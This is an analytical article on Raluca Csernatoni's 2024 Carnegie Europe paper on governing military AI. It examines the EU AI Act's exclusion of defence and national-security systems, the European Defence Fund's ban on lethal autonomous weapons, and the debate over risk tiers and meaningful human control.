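# Carnegie Europe's 2024 Paper on Military AI Governance and the EU AI Act's Defence Exclusion

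## The 2024 paper and the terms it uses

*Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024) is a policy essay of about 2,500 words on how governments should regulate armed forces' use of artificial intelligence. Its author, Raluca Csernatoni, is a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. She argues that the European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, leaves military AI without rules, that national rules cannot fill the gap, and that the EU should lead a coalition of states towards global rules.

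Carnegie Europe published the paper on 17 July 2024. The AI Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal five days earlier, according to europeansources.info, an online index of EU documents, and it entered into force on 1 August. Csernatoni was writing about a finished text that no company or authority yet had to apply. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported the work. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so the views in the paper are Csernatoni's.

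Four months before the July paper, Csernatoni (2024) surveyed EU AI policy as a whole in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that Europe's efforts alone would not produce a global standard. The July paper covers military AI, and in it she is noticeably more hopeful about the EU's ability to lead.

### The AI Act and the EU's powers over defence

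The AI Act mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. It has four risk tiers, and the duties grow with the risk. The examples below come from the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024).

| Risk tier | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments or companies | A ban |
| High | Recruitment software | Risk mitigation, high-quality data, clear user information, human oversight |
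| Transparency | Chatbots | Telling users that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Nothing, though companies may adopt voluntary codes |

Most AI falls in the bottom row. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that about 85 percent of systems would face no requirements. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay matters for the paper because Csernatoni wants the EU to model its military rules on these tiers, and the tier that relies on safeguards instead of bans has not yet been applied even to civilian AI.

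None of the four tiers covers military AI, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. In Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators justified the exclusion by citing the treaty rules on security and defence and their view that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

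Csernatoni's conclusion that security and defence "are not EU competencies" is too loose. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". But Article 24 of the same treaty gives the EU competence over "all questions relating to the Union's security", including the gradual framing of a common defence policy. Procedure limits this competence, because member states decide unanimously, with few exceptions, and cannot adopt legislative acts in this field. The EU also has no army of its own, and under Article 42 (2012 consolidated text) member states supply the forces for EU missions.

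The EU can, however, legislate on the defence industry. The European Parliament's *Common security and defence policy* explains that Parliament usually does this jointly with the Council, the body of national ministers, on separate legal bases in the treaties. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, has a budget of €8 billion. The EU can therefore finance a military AI project and attach conditions to the money, but it has much less power over how a national army uses the result. Some of Csernatoni's proposals concern the defence industry and others concern military use, and she does not separate them.

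### Military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

Military AI means any use of AI by or for armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. It includes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Csernatoni gives no exact definition of LAWS, and governments have not agreed on a binding one. The closest is in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Delegates provisionally agreed to characterise a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Sari (2026), in a working paper on the law of autonomous targeting, quotes an older definition that omits "identify" but has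 the same core. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation in the group's draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

Under any such definition, a system is a LAWS only if no person approves its strikes. A program that ranks suspected targets for an officer, who approves each strike, is therefore not a LAWS, however little time the officer spends on each name. A treaty that covered only LAWS might not restrict such a program. This supports Csernatoni's complaint that public discussion has fixed on a race to build "killer robots", and that diplomats have largely followed by debating military AI in the expert group on LAWS.

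Her own list of military uses includes battle management, forecasting, surveillance, data management, troop protection, training, logistics, supply chains, defence innovation, cybersecurity and advice on strategic decisions. The list shows that AI can be used in nearly every activity of an armed force, but she does not rank the uses by danger, and a tool that forecasts demand for spare parts needs less supervision than one that proposes targets. She calls for an outright ban only on LAWS and proposes a framework with tiers of risk for everything else.

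Many of these uses involve dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes. An image-recognition model that finds cracks in bridges can, with different training data, find vehicles. Csernatoni concludes that governments will find it harder to separate civilian from military AI than to keep track of physical objects such as nuclear weapons. She also concludes that a civilian system can drift into wartime use without anyone having designed it for that. She calls this mission creep and considers it a more troubling risk than a future "Oppenheimer moment" because it is already present.

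Meaningful human control is the usual answer to the dangers of autonomy in weapons. In its demanding form, it requires that a person be able to understand, judge and stop a use of force, not merely approve it. People disagree about what this takes in practice. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of control, which would make training and clear information part of the requirement. Negotiators in Geneva have been working with a different phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control", which lets the requirement vary more with the circumstances of each attack.

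Csernatoni sees growing agreement that human control matters, but little agreement on what it means. She also doubts that it can be maintained in practice, for three reasons: speed, complexity and opacity. A system may act faster than its operator can check, or have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee how it will behave. The operator may also have no way to see why it picked one target over another, in which case approving the choice involves no judgement. She attributes the finding to unnamed experts and doesn't support it with a particular weapon or trial.

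This doubt is in some tension with her remedy. Later in the paper she insists that a human who "exercises judgment and meaningful control" must always carry out lethal actions. If speed and opacity make human control meaningless, a rule requiring it will not change that. The two positions are consistent only if the rule bars armed forces from using any system whose operators cannot really control it. She probably intends this, since she wants LAWS prohibited, but she does not say how anyone would determine whether operators have that control.

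### The dangers and the examples

Besides mission creep, Csernatoni describes several ways military AI could go wrong. Software has failed to recognise people or has mistaken them for something else, and self-driving cars have killed people. An enemy could tamper with a targeting system so that it identifies school buses as military vehicles. When people and machines make decisions together in increasingly complex systems, one error can lead to another, with devastating results. She also expects the lack of common rules to speed the spread of arms and strain international law.

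The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The failures she points to include accidents on civilian roads, which show that AI perception is fallible but not how often it fails in combat. The school-bus attack is her own hypothetical. She describes it as a change to the system's source code made with "adversarial techniques", but that term more often refers to feeding a system deceptive inputs without changing its code. An attacker who can rewrite a weapon's code has already defeated its ordinary security, so AI is only part of the problem.

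Her evidence from actual wars is brief. In Ukraine, she cites the data company Palantir and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which have provided analysis for drone strikes and surveillance. She worries that private firms now play critical roles in military operations while their legal and ethical responsibilities remain unclear. In a single sentence on Gaza, she writes that Israel has used AI targeting systems with little human oversight, but she doesn't name a system or say how its operators reviewed its output. Yet Gaza best supports her case for looking beyond LAWS, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not address weak oversight of a targeting aid.

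In January 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed a rule that explicitly banned using its technology for weapons development and for "military and warfare". Csernatoni takes this as a sign that companies decide for themselves which military work is acceptable where governments have set no rules.

Her case does not depend on the fear that AI will destroy humanity. She mentions the comparison with the atomic bomb early on, but conditionally, and later writes that AI risks, "while potentially catastrophic, remain speculative and hyped" compared with the bomb's tangible devastation. Her March paper similarly asked whose interests the talk of extinction served. She acknowledges that this view creates a practical difficulty, because states that disagree about how large a danger is will struggle to agree on limits. She draws some lessons from nuclear arms control but does not treat it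 as a template, because AI models are far easier to copy and pass on than warheads, and hardware controls cover only part of the technology.

### The argument in five steps

Csernatoni does not number her argument, but it runs as follows.

1. Military AI is dangerous and spreading. The United States and China are competing for it, China has made "intelligentized warfare" part of its defence doctrine, and private companies are supplying armies at war.
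2. The AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, excludes military uses.
3. National rules are insufficient, because the effects of military AI cross borders and because EU members already cooperate on defence.
4. Existing international initiatives are weak. The summits on responsible military AI, an American political declaration and a UN resolution have produced, in her view, mainly non-binding and diluted norms.
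5. The EU should therefore build its own framework for dual-use and military AI, drawing on the AI Act's risk tiers, and lead a broad coalition for global rules.

The first four steps, if they hold, show that something is missing, but not that the EU should be the one to supply it. For that, Csernatoni claims that the EU's "pioneering AI Act" leaves it "uniquely placed" to lead. The Act is awkward support for this claim, since it excludes military AI, the subject on which she wants the EU to lead. A defender could reply that the Act still gives the EU experience in writing AI rules and a method that others might borrow. It is harder to show that experience with recruitment software and chatbots carries over to targeting, and she does not argue this fully.

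The paper is an advocacy essay and contains no new data. Csernatoni treats the exclusion as a plain fact, without closely reading the wording of Article 2(3). She drafts no rules and does not specify which military uses other than LAWS belong in the prohibited tier, what duties would apply to high-risk military systems, or who would inspect them.

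## Which systems the AI Act excludes

In two sentences on the exclusion, Csernatoni writes that the Act "explicitly excludes military AI from its purview" and attributes this to member states' sovereign right to ensure their national security and protect their most advanced defence capabilities. The exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone sells or uses a system. The Act therefore covers some technology that armies use and excludes much that is not military, such as the work of intelligence agencies.

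### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision in *Article 2 Scope* alongside Recital 24, in which the legislators explain what they meant by it. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it.

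The most important word in the exclusion is "exclusively", which means that a product a company sells for both defence and a civilian purpose, including policing, stays inside the Act. But the phrase "where and in so far" applies the test to each sale and each use, so software that is excluded when soldiers use it can still be covered when police use it.

The exclusion holds whether an army uses a system "with or without modification", so an ordinary commercial product that an army buys does not come under the Act merely because it wasn't designed for war. The exclusion also holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. The Act does not apply to a private company analysing drone footage for an army. It probably does apply to an army that uses the same software to search for flood victims, because the legislators listed humanitarian work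 among the purposes that bring a system back under the Act.

Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems that run abroad if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally applies to foreign companies when their systems' output is for use in the EU. Without the exclusion, an American firm that used AI on American servers to analyse satellite images for a European army would have to comply. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, whichever body they entrust with the work.

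In Recital 24, the legislators cite international law to justify only the defence part of the exclusion. This is at least a common body of law, though international humanitarian law has no specific requirements for training data. For national security, they cite member states' sole responsibility, the agencies' operational needs, and the national rules that already bind those agencies. There are 27 sets of these rules, and the legislators did not say what they must contain.

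### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, also excluded AI for national security and defence purposes, as Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text kept all three exclusions.

National governments wanted the change, which Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes to "a number of Member States" without naming them. France's position is the best documented. At a meeting of ambassadors on 18 November 2022, its representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes quoted in Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI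 regulation*. The remark, made during an argument over surveillance in public spaces, shows that France defended the exclusion but not that France drafted it.

The wording predates the Council's position on AI. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces it to 2021, when member states put an almost identical clause into their version of a planned regulation on electronic privacy. She reads that clause as a response to their defeat in the EU's Court of Justice the year before.

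Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum, opposed the exclusion because they feared that governments would stretch "national security" to cover ordinary state business such as border management. They were mostly concerned about the surveillance of people inside Europe, whereas Csernatoni worries about war. The 2021 draft would have addressed much of their complaint, but it already excluded purely military AI and so would not have addressed Csernatoni's concern.

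### Six cases

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, include a few examples of how the exclusion works. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. Together, the guidelines and Recital 24 settle most of the cases below.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Targeting software that a company sells only to an army | Outside the Act |
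| The same software, on loan to the police for a month | Inside the Act for the police use |
| A surveillance product on sale to both an army and border police | Inside the Act, though the army's own use stays outside |
| A civilian chatbot that a defence ministry buys | Defence use outside; the company's civilian product and the ministry's civilian uses inside |
| A general-purpose model supplied only to armed forces | Unsettled; the wording points to inside |
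| A private contractor using AI for an intelligence agency | Outside the Act |

Targeting software for an army is a clear example of a system the AI Act excludes, whether the army wrote it or bought it from a private firm.

If the police borrow a military AI system for even a month, the Act applies, because Recital 24 covers temporary use for law enforcement. Under the recital, the organisation that puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies, and the Commission adds that it must verify this before it starts. Here that organisation is the police, who did not build the software and may know little about how it works. Their obligations depend on the task. The Act bans using the system to predict who will commit a crime from personality traits alone, and many other police uses count as high-risk.

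The Commission gives a close parallel, a company that offers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) for both law enforcement and national security. It calls this a "dual use" system and holds the company responsible for making it comply with the Act. The army can still use the product for defence without following the Act. Vogiatzoglou concludes that suppliers to both markets will have to develop at least two versions, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, because armed forces are free to buy the compliant version. Some suppliers may find it cheaper to make only that version, in which case armies would be buying systems that meet the Act's requirements.

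A government could try to take the product out of the Act by declaring border police work to be national security, since the product would then have only excluded purposes. The Commission's guidelines, however, place police work against threats to public security inside the Act, along with the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Even inside the Act, the rules for these systems are lighter than for most high-risk AI. *Automating Authority*, a report on police and border AI by the civil liberties group Statewatch, points out that suppliers may register such systems in a non-public part of the EU database and leave out how they work.

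According to the last sentence of Recital 24, a product sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for defence. A defence ministry can therefore have a commercial chatbot summarise intelligence reports without following the Act, while the company that sells it keeps its duties for the version on the open market. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide by the software vendor Modulos, treats a ministry's recruitment tools as high-risk, like any other employer's. This fits the purpose test, since sorting applications for office jobs is not a defence purpose. Although the Act applies to military systems when they are put to civilian use, it does not cover the military use of civilian systems, which bears on Csernatoni's fear of mission creep, in which civilian AI gradually comes to be used in war.

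The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for the systems that companies build on them. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems". The research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models", so the legislators could have named models here too. On a literal reading, a company that sold a model only to armed forces would still have to meet the duties for general-purpose models. Modulos takes a similar view of models in classified settings. However, the reasons in Recital 24 apply equally to military models, and the reservation for national security is not limited to systems. The Commission's examples do not address whether the exclusion covers models.

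As an example of a use outside the Act, the Commission describes a national intelligence agency asking a private operator to gather intelligence with live facial recognition or similar tools.

### The Court of Justice objection

The exclusion is also most open to legal challenge where it covers contractors. In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in two surveillance cases, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, on national laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or pass it to security agencies. The governments argued that national security lay outside EU law. The Court held that this was true only of what the state does itself, and that EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law regulates.

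Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, since it applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou writes that it therefore "arguably" conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. The Commission did not resolve this tension. Its guidelines quote the Court's statement that a national security measure "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and three paragraphs later give the example of the private operator.

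The objection is a fairly weak reason to strike out the clause. The Court was interpreting an existing directive on electronic privacy, and it stopped governments from exempting themselves from a law that already covered the companies involved. The EU's own legislators set the AI Act's limit, and the two rulings do not oblige them to regulate everything they could.

The case law of the EU Court of Justice gives a reason to read the exclusion clause narrowly. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly and has its own definition of national security, which centres on threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. The boundary with public security is harder to draw because the Court distinguishes the two largely by how serious and specific a threat is, which a company can hardly know when it puts a product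 on sale.

Data protection law also limits the exclusion's effect. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply if a contractor analyses personal data that an internet provider first collected. None of this gives Csernatoni's argument much support, because neither ruling concerned armed forces.

### Military systems in civilian use

Critics also object to when the Act starts to apply. Before selling a high-risk civilian system, a company must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets rules such as those on risk management, data and cybersecurity. A purely military system does not undergo this assessment. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports the view of Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too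 late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data, trained the models or built in their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that systems trained on classified data, or on data gathered without consent, may be unable to meet civilian standards.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that the Act applies as soon as anyone uses a military system for civilian purposes, "even briefly". He is right about the law, and Recital 24 supports him. But Ajanovic's complaint is about what anyone can still find out by the time the duties begin, which his reply doesn't address.

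Ajanovic's contrast with civilian AI needs some qualification, because the Act does not cover research and development before a product reaches the market, so regulators do not normally inspect civilian systems during training either. But a civilian developer knows an assessment is coming, so it has a reason to keep records. A defence company may have no such records, or may be unable to share them. Without the required documentation, a system does not comply with the Act, which should block the civilian use. But in practice that depends on a regulator learning that the system has changed hands, and secrecy makes that less likely.

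### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the exclusion, in Article 2(3), unchanged. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13 on overlaps with product safety law. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

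The postponement weakens Gambula's reply for now, because the high-risk duties will not apply to policing and border control until 2 December 2027. If an army lent its software to the police today, the bans would apply, but the high-risk rules on data, documentation and human oversight would not. Systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators did not say whether a system previously sold only for military use counts as already on the market or in service.

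Another change could help with the missing records. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must now provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it clearly specifies that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a defence company could put that in every contract. It is also doubtful whether the duty binds a company whose original sale was outside the Act.

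### How far the one-line description holds

Csernatoni is right about the central case, a weapon's targeting software, which the Act does not regulate. No amendment has changed that. Her explanation for the exclusion is only partly right. In Recital 24, the legislators did cite national responsibility for security, but not the need to protect advanced capabilities. They also relied on international law, which she leaves out.

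"Military AI" is an inaccurate label for what the Act excludes. Suppliers of products with both military and civilian buyers must comply, while intelligence work is outside the Act even when a private company does it. This affects the paper's proposal for an EU framework covering "dual-use and military AI applications", because the Act already covers dual-use products when companies sell them for civilian purposes. A new framework would have to add rules for purely military systems and for armed forces' use of civilian ones, the areas that member states have guarded most closely.

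## Whether the EU should set rules for military AI

Csernatoni gives two reasons for not leaving military AI to national governments alone. Its effects cross borders, and EU members have shown, through programmes such as the European Defence Fund, that they can coordinate on defence. Both are true, but they aren't enough to justify EU rules. Governments can coordinate without EU law, and developing equipment together doesn't mean they agree on how to use it.

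### Effects that cross borders

In a joint operation, one country's software may recommend a target that another country's artillery then strikes. The officers who fire may not know how their ally tested it. That is a good reason for allies to agree on tests in advance. But the "coordinated governance and oversight" that Csernatoni calls for could take many forms, such as a treaty, a NATO standard, or an agreement between defence ministries to share test results.

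Carnegie Europe's paper could have made a stronger argument for EU rules from competition between member states. If one government requires expensive testing and its neighbour does not, companies have a reason to develop their systems in the neighbouring country, which puts the stricter government's own industry at a disadvantage. A common rule would remove the advantage of looser requirements within the EU, but not for suppliers elsewhere. How much this matters in defence is uncertain, because an arms company's most important customer is often its own government.

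NATO was the obvious alternative to the EU when Csernatoni wrote, but is now a weaker one. *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Tallinn, describes how the alliance drew up an ethical baseline for military AI that depended on American leadership. The second Trump administration then dropped many of the concerns behind it. NATO still has its technical standards, but European governments that want common ethical rules have more reason to look to the EU than they did in 2024.

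### What the European Defence Fund shows

The European Defence Fund is good evidence that member states can develop weapons together. Most projects need at least three organisations from three countries, and at least two governments must intend to buy the product or use the technology for prototypes and later stages. A 2024 amendment raised the fund's budget from about €8 billion to €9.45 billion. In its 2025 round, the Commission chose 57 projects worth €1.07 billion, with 634 participants from 26 member states and Norway, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*.

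These participants volunteered, and the EU paid them. Accepting a subsidy for a joint drone project does not show that a government would accept limits on how its army uses the drone.

The EU's involvement in military AI extends to funding the whole of FaRADAI, a research project on AI for armed forces. The project's factsheet, the European Union's *FaRADAI* (2022), gives the cost as about €18.5 million over 42 months and lists 35 organisations in 13 countries, including Thales, Leonardo and Rheinmetall Electronics. The researchers are working on "frugal learning", in which a system adapts to its surroundings, partly from its users' corrections, without help from expert developers.

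No EU body has the authority to track what happens to the results after a project like this ends. When Besliu asked the Commission about this, a spokesperson replied that the EDF is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". She also asked Hensoldt, one of the companies involved, about FaRADAI, and it referred her to the project's coordinator and the EU. Under the fund's rules, companies generally own what they develop, and member states decide on exports. A company must notify the Commission before transferring ownership outside the participating countries, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms the EU's security interests. These rules protect European technology but give the Commission no say over how a European army uses it.

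This is a particular problem for FaRADAI. The Commission screens a proposal for ethical issues before signing the funding agreement, when the system does not yet exist. If the research succeeds, the resulting systems will keep changing while soldiers use them, long after any review in Brussels.

### The fund's ban on autonomous weapons

Csernatoni cites the EDF as proof of cooperation but omits the funding rule that best supports her argument. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars EU funding for projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and attack. It exempts early warning systems and countermeasures with a defensive purpose. The same article bars funding for any product that international law prohibits.

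*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, calls the Fund's regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation shows that member states and Parliament can agree to limit military AI when the limit is a condition of EU funding.

The clause is narrow, however. It requires only the "possibility" of human control, so a weapon with a manual mode that nobody uses in combat might qualify. It covers strikes against humans, which leaves unclear whether it applies to a weapon that targets vehicles with people inside. The legislators did not define meaningful human control. A government can still pay from its own budget for a weapon the EDF will not fund.

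The ban may also be temporary. The EDF runs until 31 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal its regulation and move defence research into a new European Competitiveness Fund. The new fund would have €234.3 billion for 2028 to 2034, part of it for defence. EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555* reproduces the proposed articles on collaborative defence research, who may receive defence money and how to judge defence bids, and none of them contains an equivalent of the ban. The new fund could still include one, because its general eligibility conditions also apply to defence projects, and Parliament and the Council can amend the text. Parliament's industry committee had reached the draft stage by 20 April 2026, the date of Ehler and Nica's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the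 European Parliament* (2026). An obvious first step for anyone who wants EU rules on military AI is to try to preserve the ban, since keeping an existing condition is easier than writing a new law.

### Rules that already bind armed forces

The paper opens by describing a "perilous regulatory void", by which Csernatoni means the lack of a comprehensive global framework for military AI. "Void" is misleading, because international humanitarian law already limits how armies may use AI. The law applies to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

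States must also check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which all EU members have joined, requires this check when a state develops or buys the weapon. The check is a weak safeguard for AI, partly because each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the result. The duty also applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets is any of these.

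Emanuele Gambula of Lexify told Besliu that military AI also has to meet technical standards for procurement, certification and operations, which he called "de facto mandatory". He is right that an army will not normally buy a drone that doesn't meet them. NATO, for instance, has airworthiness requirements for unmanned aircraft, and the European Defence Agency, through which member states cooperate on military equipment, publishes European ones. But an airworthiness certificate shows only that a drone can fly safely, not that its software can tell a tank from a tractor. Gambula also acknowledges that national authorities choose which of the shared European frameworks to adopt.

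In May 2025, the European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. The agency cannot legislate, so the paper is guidance that defence ministries may ignore.

The void Csernatoni describes is therefore limited to a lack of shared binding rules among EU members on how to test military AI, what records to keep, and who outside the defence ministry may check the tests and records. Humanitarian law makes a commander responsible for an unlawful strike, but it sets no acceptable error rate for the software that suggested the strike.

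### Sorting military systems into tiers

To fill the gap, Csernatoni proposes an EU framework "drawing on the AI Act's tiered approach to risk assessment". An official using it might have to assign risk tiers to a logistics planner that forecasts demand for spare parts, a system that ranks suspected targets for an officer to approve, and a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS).

The AI Act's measure of risk, which is harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, would be hard to apply to military AI. A recruitment program is high-risk because it might hurt people when it goes wrong, whereas a weapon hurts people when it works as intended. By this measure, an accurate targeting system would be more dangerous than a useless one, and almost everything an army uses in combat would belong in the top risk tier. But a missile-defence battery that fires without human approval would rank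 as fairly safe, because its targets are missiles.

A better measure would be the risk of unlawful or mistaken harm. The official would ask how directly the system's output leads to the use of force, whether civilians are likely to be nearby, and whether the operator has the time and information to catch an error. The table applies both measures and splits LAWS into two kinds.

| System | Tier by harm to people | Tier by unlawful or mistaken harm | Possible rule |
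|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | Minimal | Minimal, but higher if it schedules medical evacuation | Ordinary software testing |
| Target-recommendation system | High or prohibited | High | Realistic tests, a record of every recommendation, enough time and evidence to reject it |
| LAWS that attacks people | Prohibited | Prohibited | A ban |
| Missile defence that fires automatically | Low | High | Limits on where and when it may fire, and a way to stop it |

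The last row poses a difficulty for Csernatoni's call to prohibit LAWS without exception, because a battery that selects and engages missiles by itself could count as one. The EDF clause avoids this by covering only strikes against humans and exempting defensive countermeasures. Her ban would need similar wording, or it could prohibit a defence that works only because it reacts faster than a person.

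The new measure is harder to apply than the old one. Estimating how often a targeting system is wrong requires finding out who the people it selected really were, which is often impossible in a war. Tests on old data help only as long as the enemy keeps behaving as before. Defence ministries would also have an incentive to place their own systems in a low tier, so a framework without outside reviewers would not achieve much. The EDF offers a modest precedent for outside review, since the Commission already uses independent experts, some with a background in defence ethics, to screen proposals.

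The EU could impose only some of these rules, and the ones it could most easily enforce are generally those that apply before a system is used in combat. It can require a supplier to test a system and keep records, either as a condition of funding or through law on the defence industry. But the armed forces, which answer to national governments, decide how long an officer must spend on each target.

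### How Csernatoni developed the proposal

Csernatoni returned to the subject several times after 2024. In May 2025 she examined the EU's shift towards deregulating AI in another Carnegie Europe paper, *The EU's AI Power Play*. That shift makes her proposal harder to achieve, because the institutions that would have to write risk tiers for military AI have since postponed the rules for high-risk civilian AI.

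By April 2026, Csernatoni's demands were more specific. In *The Fog of AI War* (2026), she calls for enforceable European red lines at every stage of a system's life, from research and procurement through export controls to military doctrine. She also wants some targeting decisions to stay slow, and argues that armies should value the "deliberative pause", the time a person needs to evaluate a recommendation and overrule it.

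The paper's main evidence is Lavender, an Israeli system that used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men. According to reports cited in the paper, analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one analyst could approve 180 recommendations in an hour. A second system, Gospel, generated 200 recommendations for infrastructure targets in under two weeks, when human officers might have produced 50 in a year. That rate is more than a hundred times higher, so each target got less attention unless the number of reviewers grew to match.

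This is much better evidence than the single sentence on Gaza in the 2024 paper. It also helps with a question she left open there, how to tell whether operators really control a system. An inspector can measure the time per decision and count how often officers reject a recommendation. An average of twenty seconds per decision is strong evidence that an officer did not use judgement. Neither number can prove that an officer did, and an hour's review is worth little if the officer sees only a score.

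Csernatoni also views the technology more favourably in this article. She writes that any serious European policy must start by accepting that military AI saves lives, for instance by coordinating air defences fast enough to stop ballistic missiles, and that adversaries will use it whatever democracies decide. The rule has to depend on the task, because a mandatory pause would defeat the purpose of a missile-defence system but is usually possible before a planned strike on people.

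In *When AI Agents Attack* (July 2026), Csernatoni and Pawlak examine autonomous cyber operations, in which software agents find and exploit weaknesses with little human direction. They argue that the EU has plenty of rules, but that these suit human operators and software that doesn't change. They also warn Europe against relying on the safeguards of American AI companies, because Washington can put those companies under pressure, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. They want Europe to have its own procurement conditions and "runtime oversight", meaning checks on a system while it is working.

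Runtime oversight fixes a weakness in the 2024 proposal. An official assigns a tier to a system based on its state when assessed, but a system that learns in use may soon behave differently. Europe is already developing such military software. The law firm CMS describes AIDA, a project to build cyber-defence agents that can respond to attacks autonomously or semi-autonomously. Procurement conditions are also easier to introduce than a new EU law, because a defence ministry can write them into its next contract.

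### The case for faster adoption

Other analysts think Europe's more urgent problem is too little military AI. In *The Neo-Prime Time*, an October 2026 brief for ICDS, Tevian Thomson warns that Europe "risks trailing" in a technology that may shift the balance in war as drones have in Ukraine. He wants Europe to build up its own defence AI companies quickly. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to some of its most advanced models, which he takes as proof that depending on American suppliers is a strategic weakness.

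If Europe has few systems of its own, rules for European suppliers will apply to little of the software its armies use, and others will have designed the rest to other standards. This is a serious objection to putting rules first, though it does not show that Europe should do without them. In its November brief, ICDS calls on Europeans to speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI, and says Europe does not treat speed as an end in itself. Finabel (2026), a Brussels centre that promotes cooperation between European armies, goes further, arguing that the EU can become more competitive while insisting on humanitarian standards.

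The two aims do conflict, because assessment takes time. Russia and China bring out new drone technology every three to six months, according to the European Parliament's resolution of 22 January 2026, *Drones and new systems of warfare*. If an assessment takes a year, the army receives a system that is two or more generations old. Tiered assessment could ease the problem but not remove it. Logistics planning software would need hardly any checks, so reviewers could concentrate on targeting software, but that is also what soldiers at the front most urgently want updated.

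Parliament wanted both speed and control, but did not say which should take priority. In the resolution, members ask governments to allow the conditional use of systems that have not completed certification. They recall with approval that Ukrainian drones have identified and attacked military targets autonomously, and encourage the EDF to keep supporting AI for autonomous drones. Three paragraphs later, they call on member states to keep meaningful human control over lethal force by applying a "human-in-the-loop principle", which drones that pick and attack their own targets do not obviously meet.

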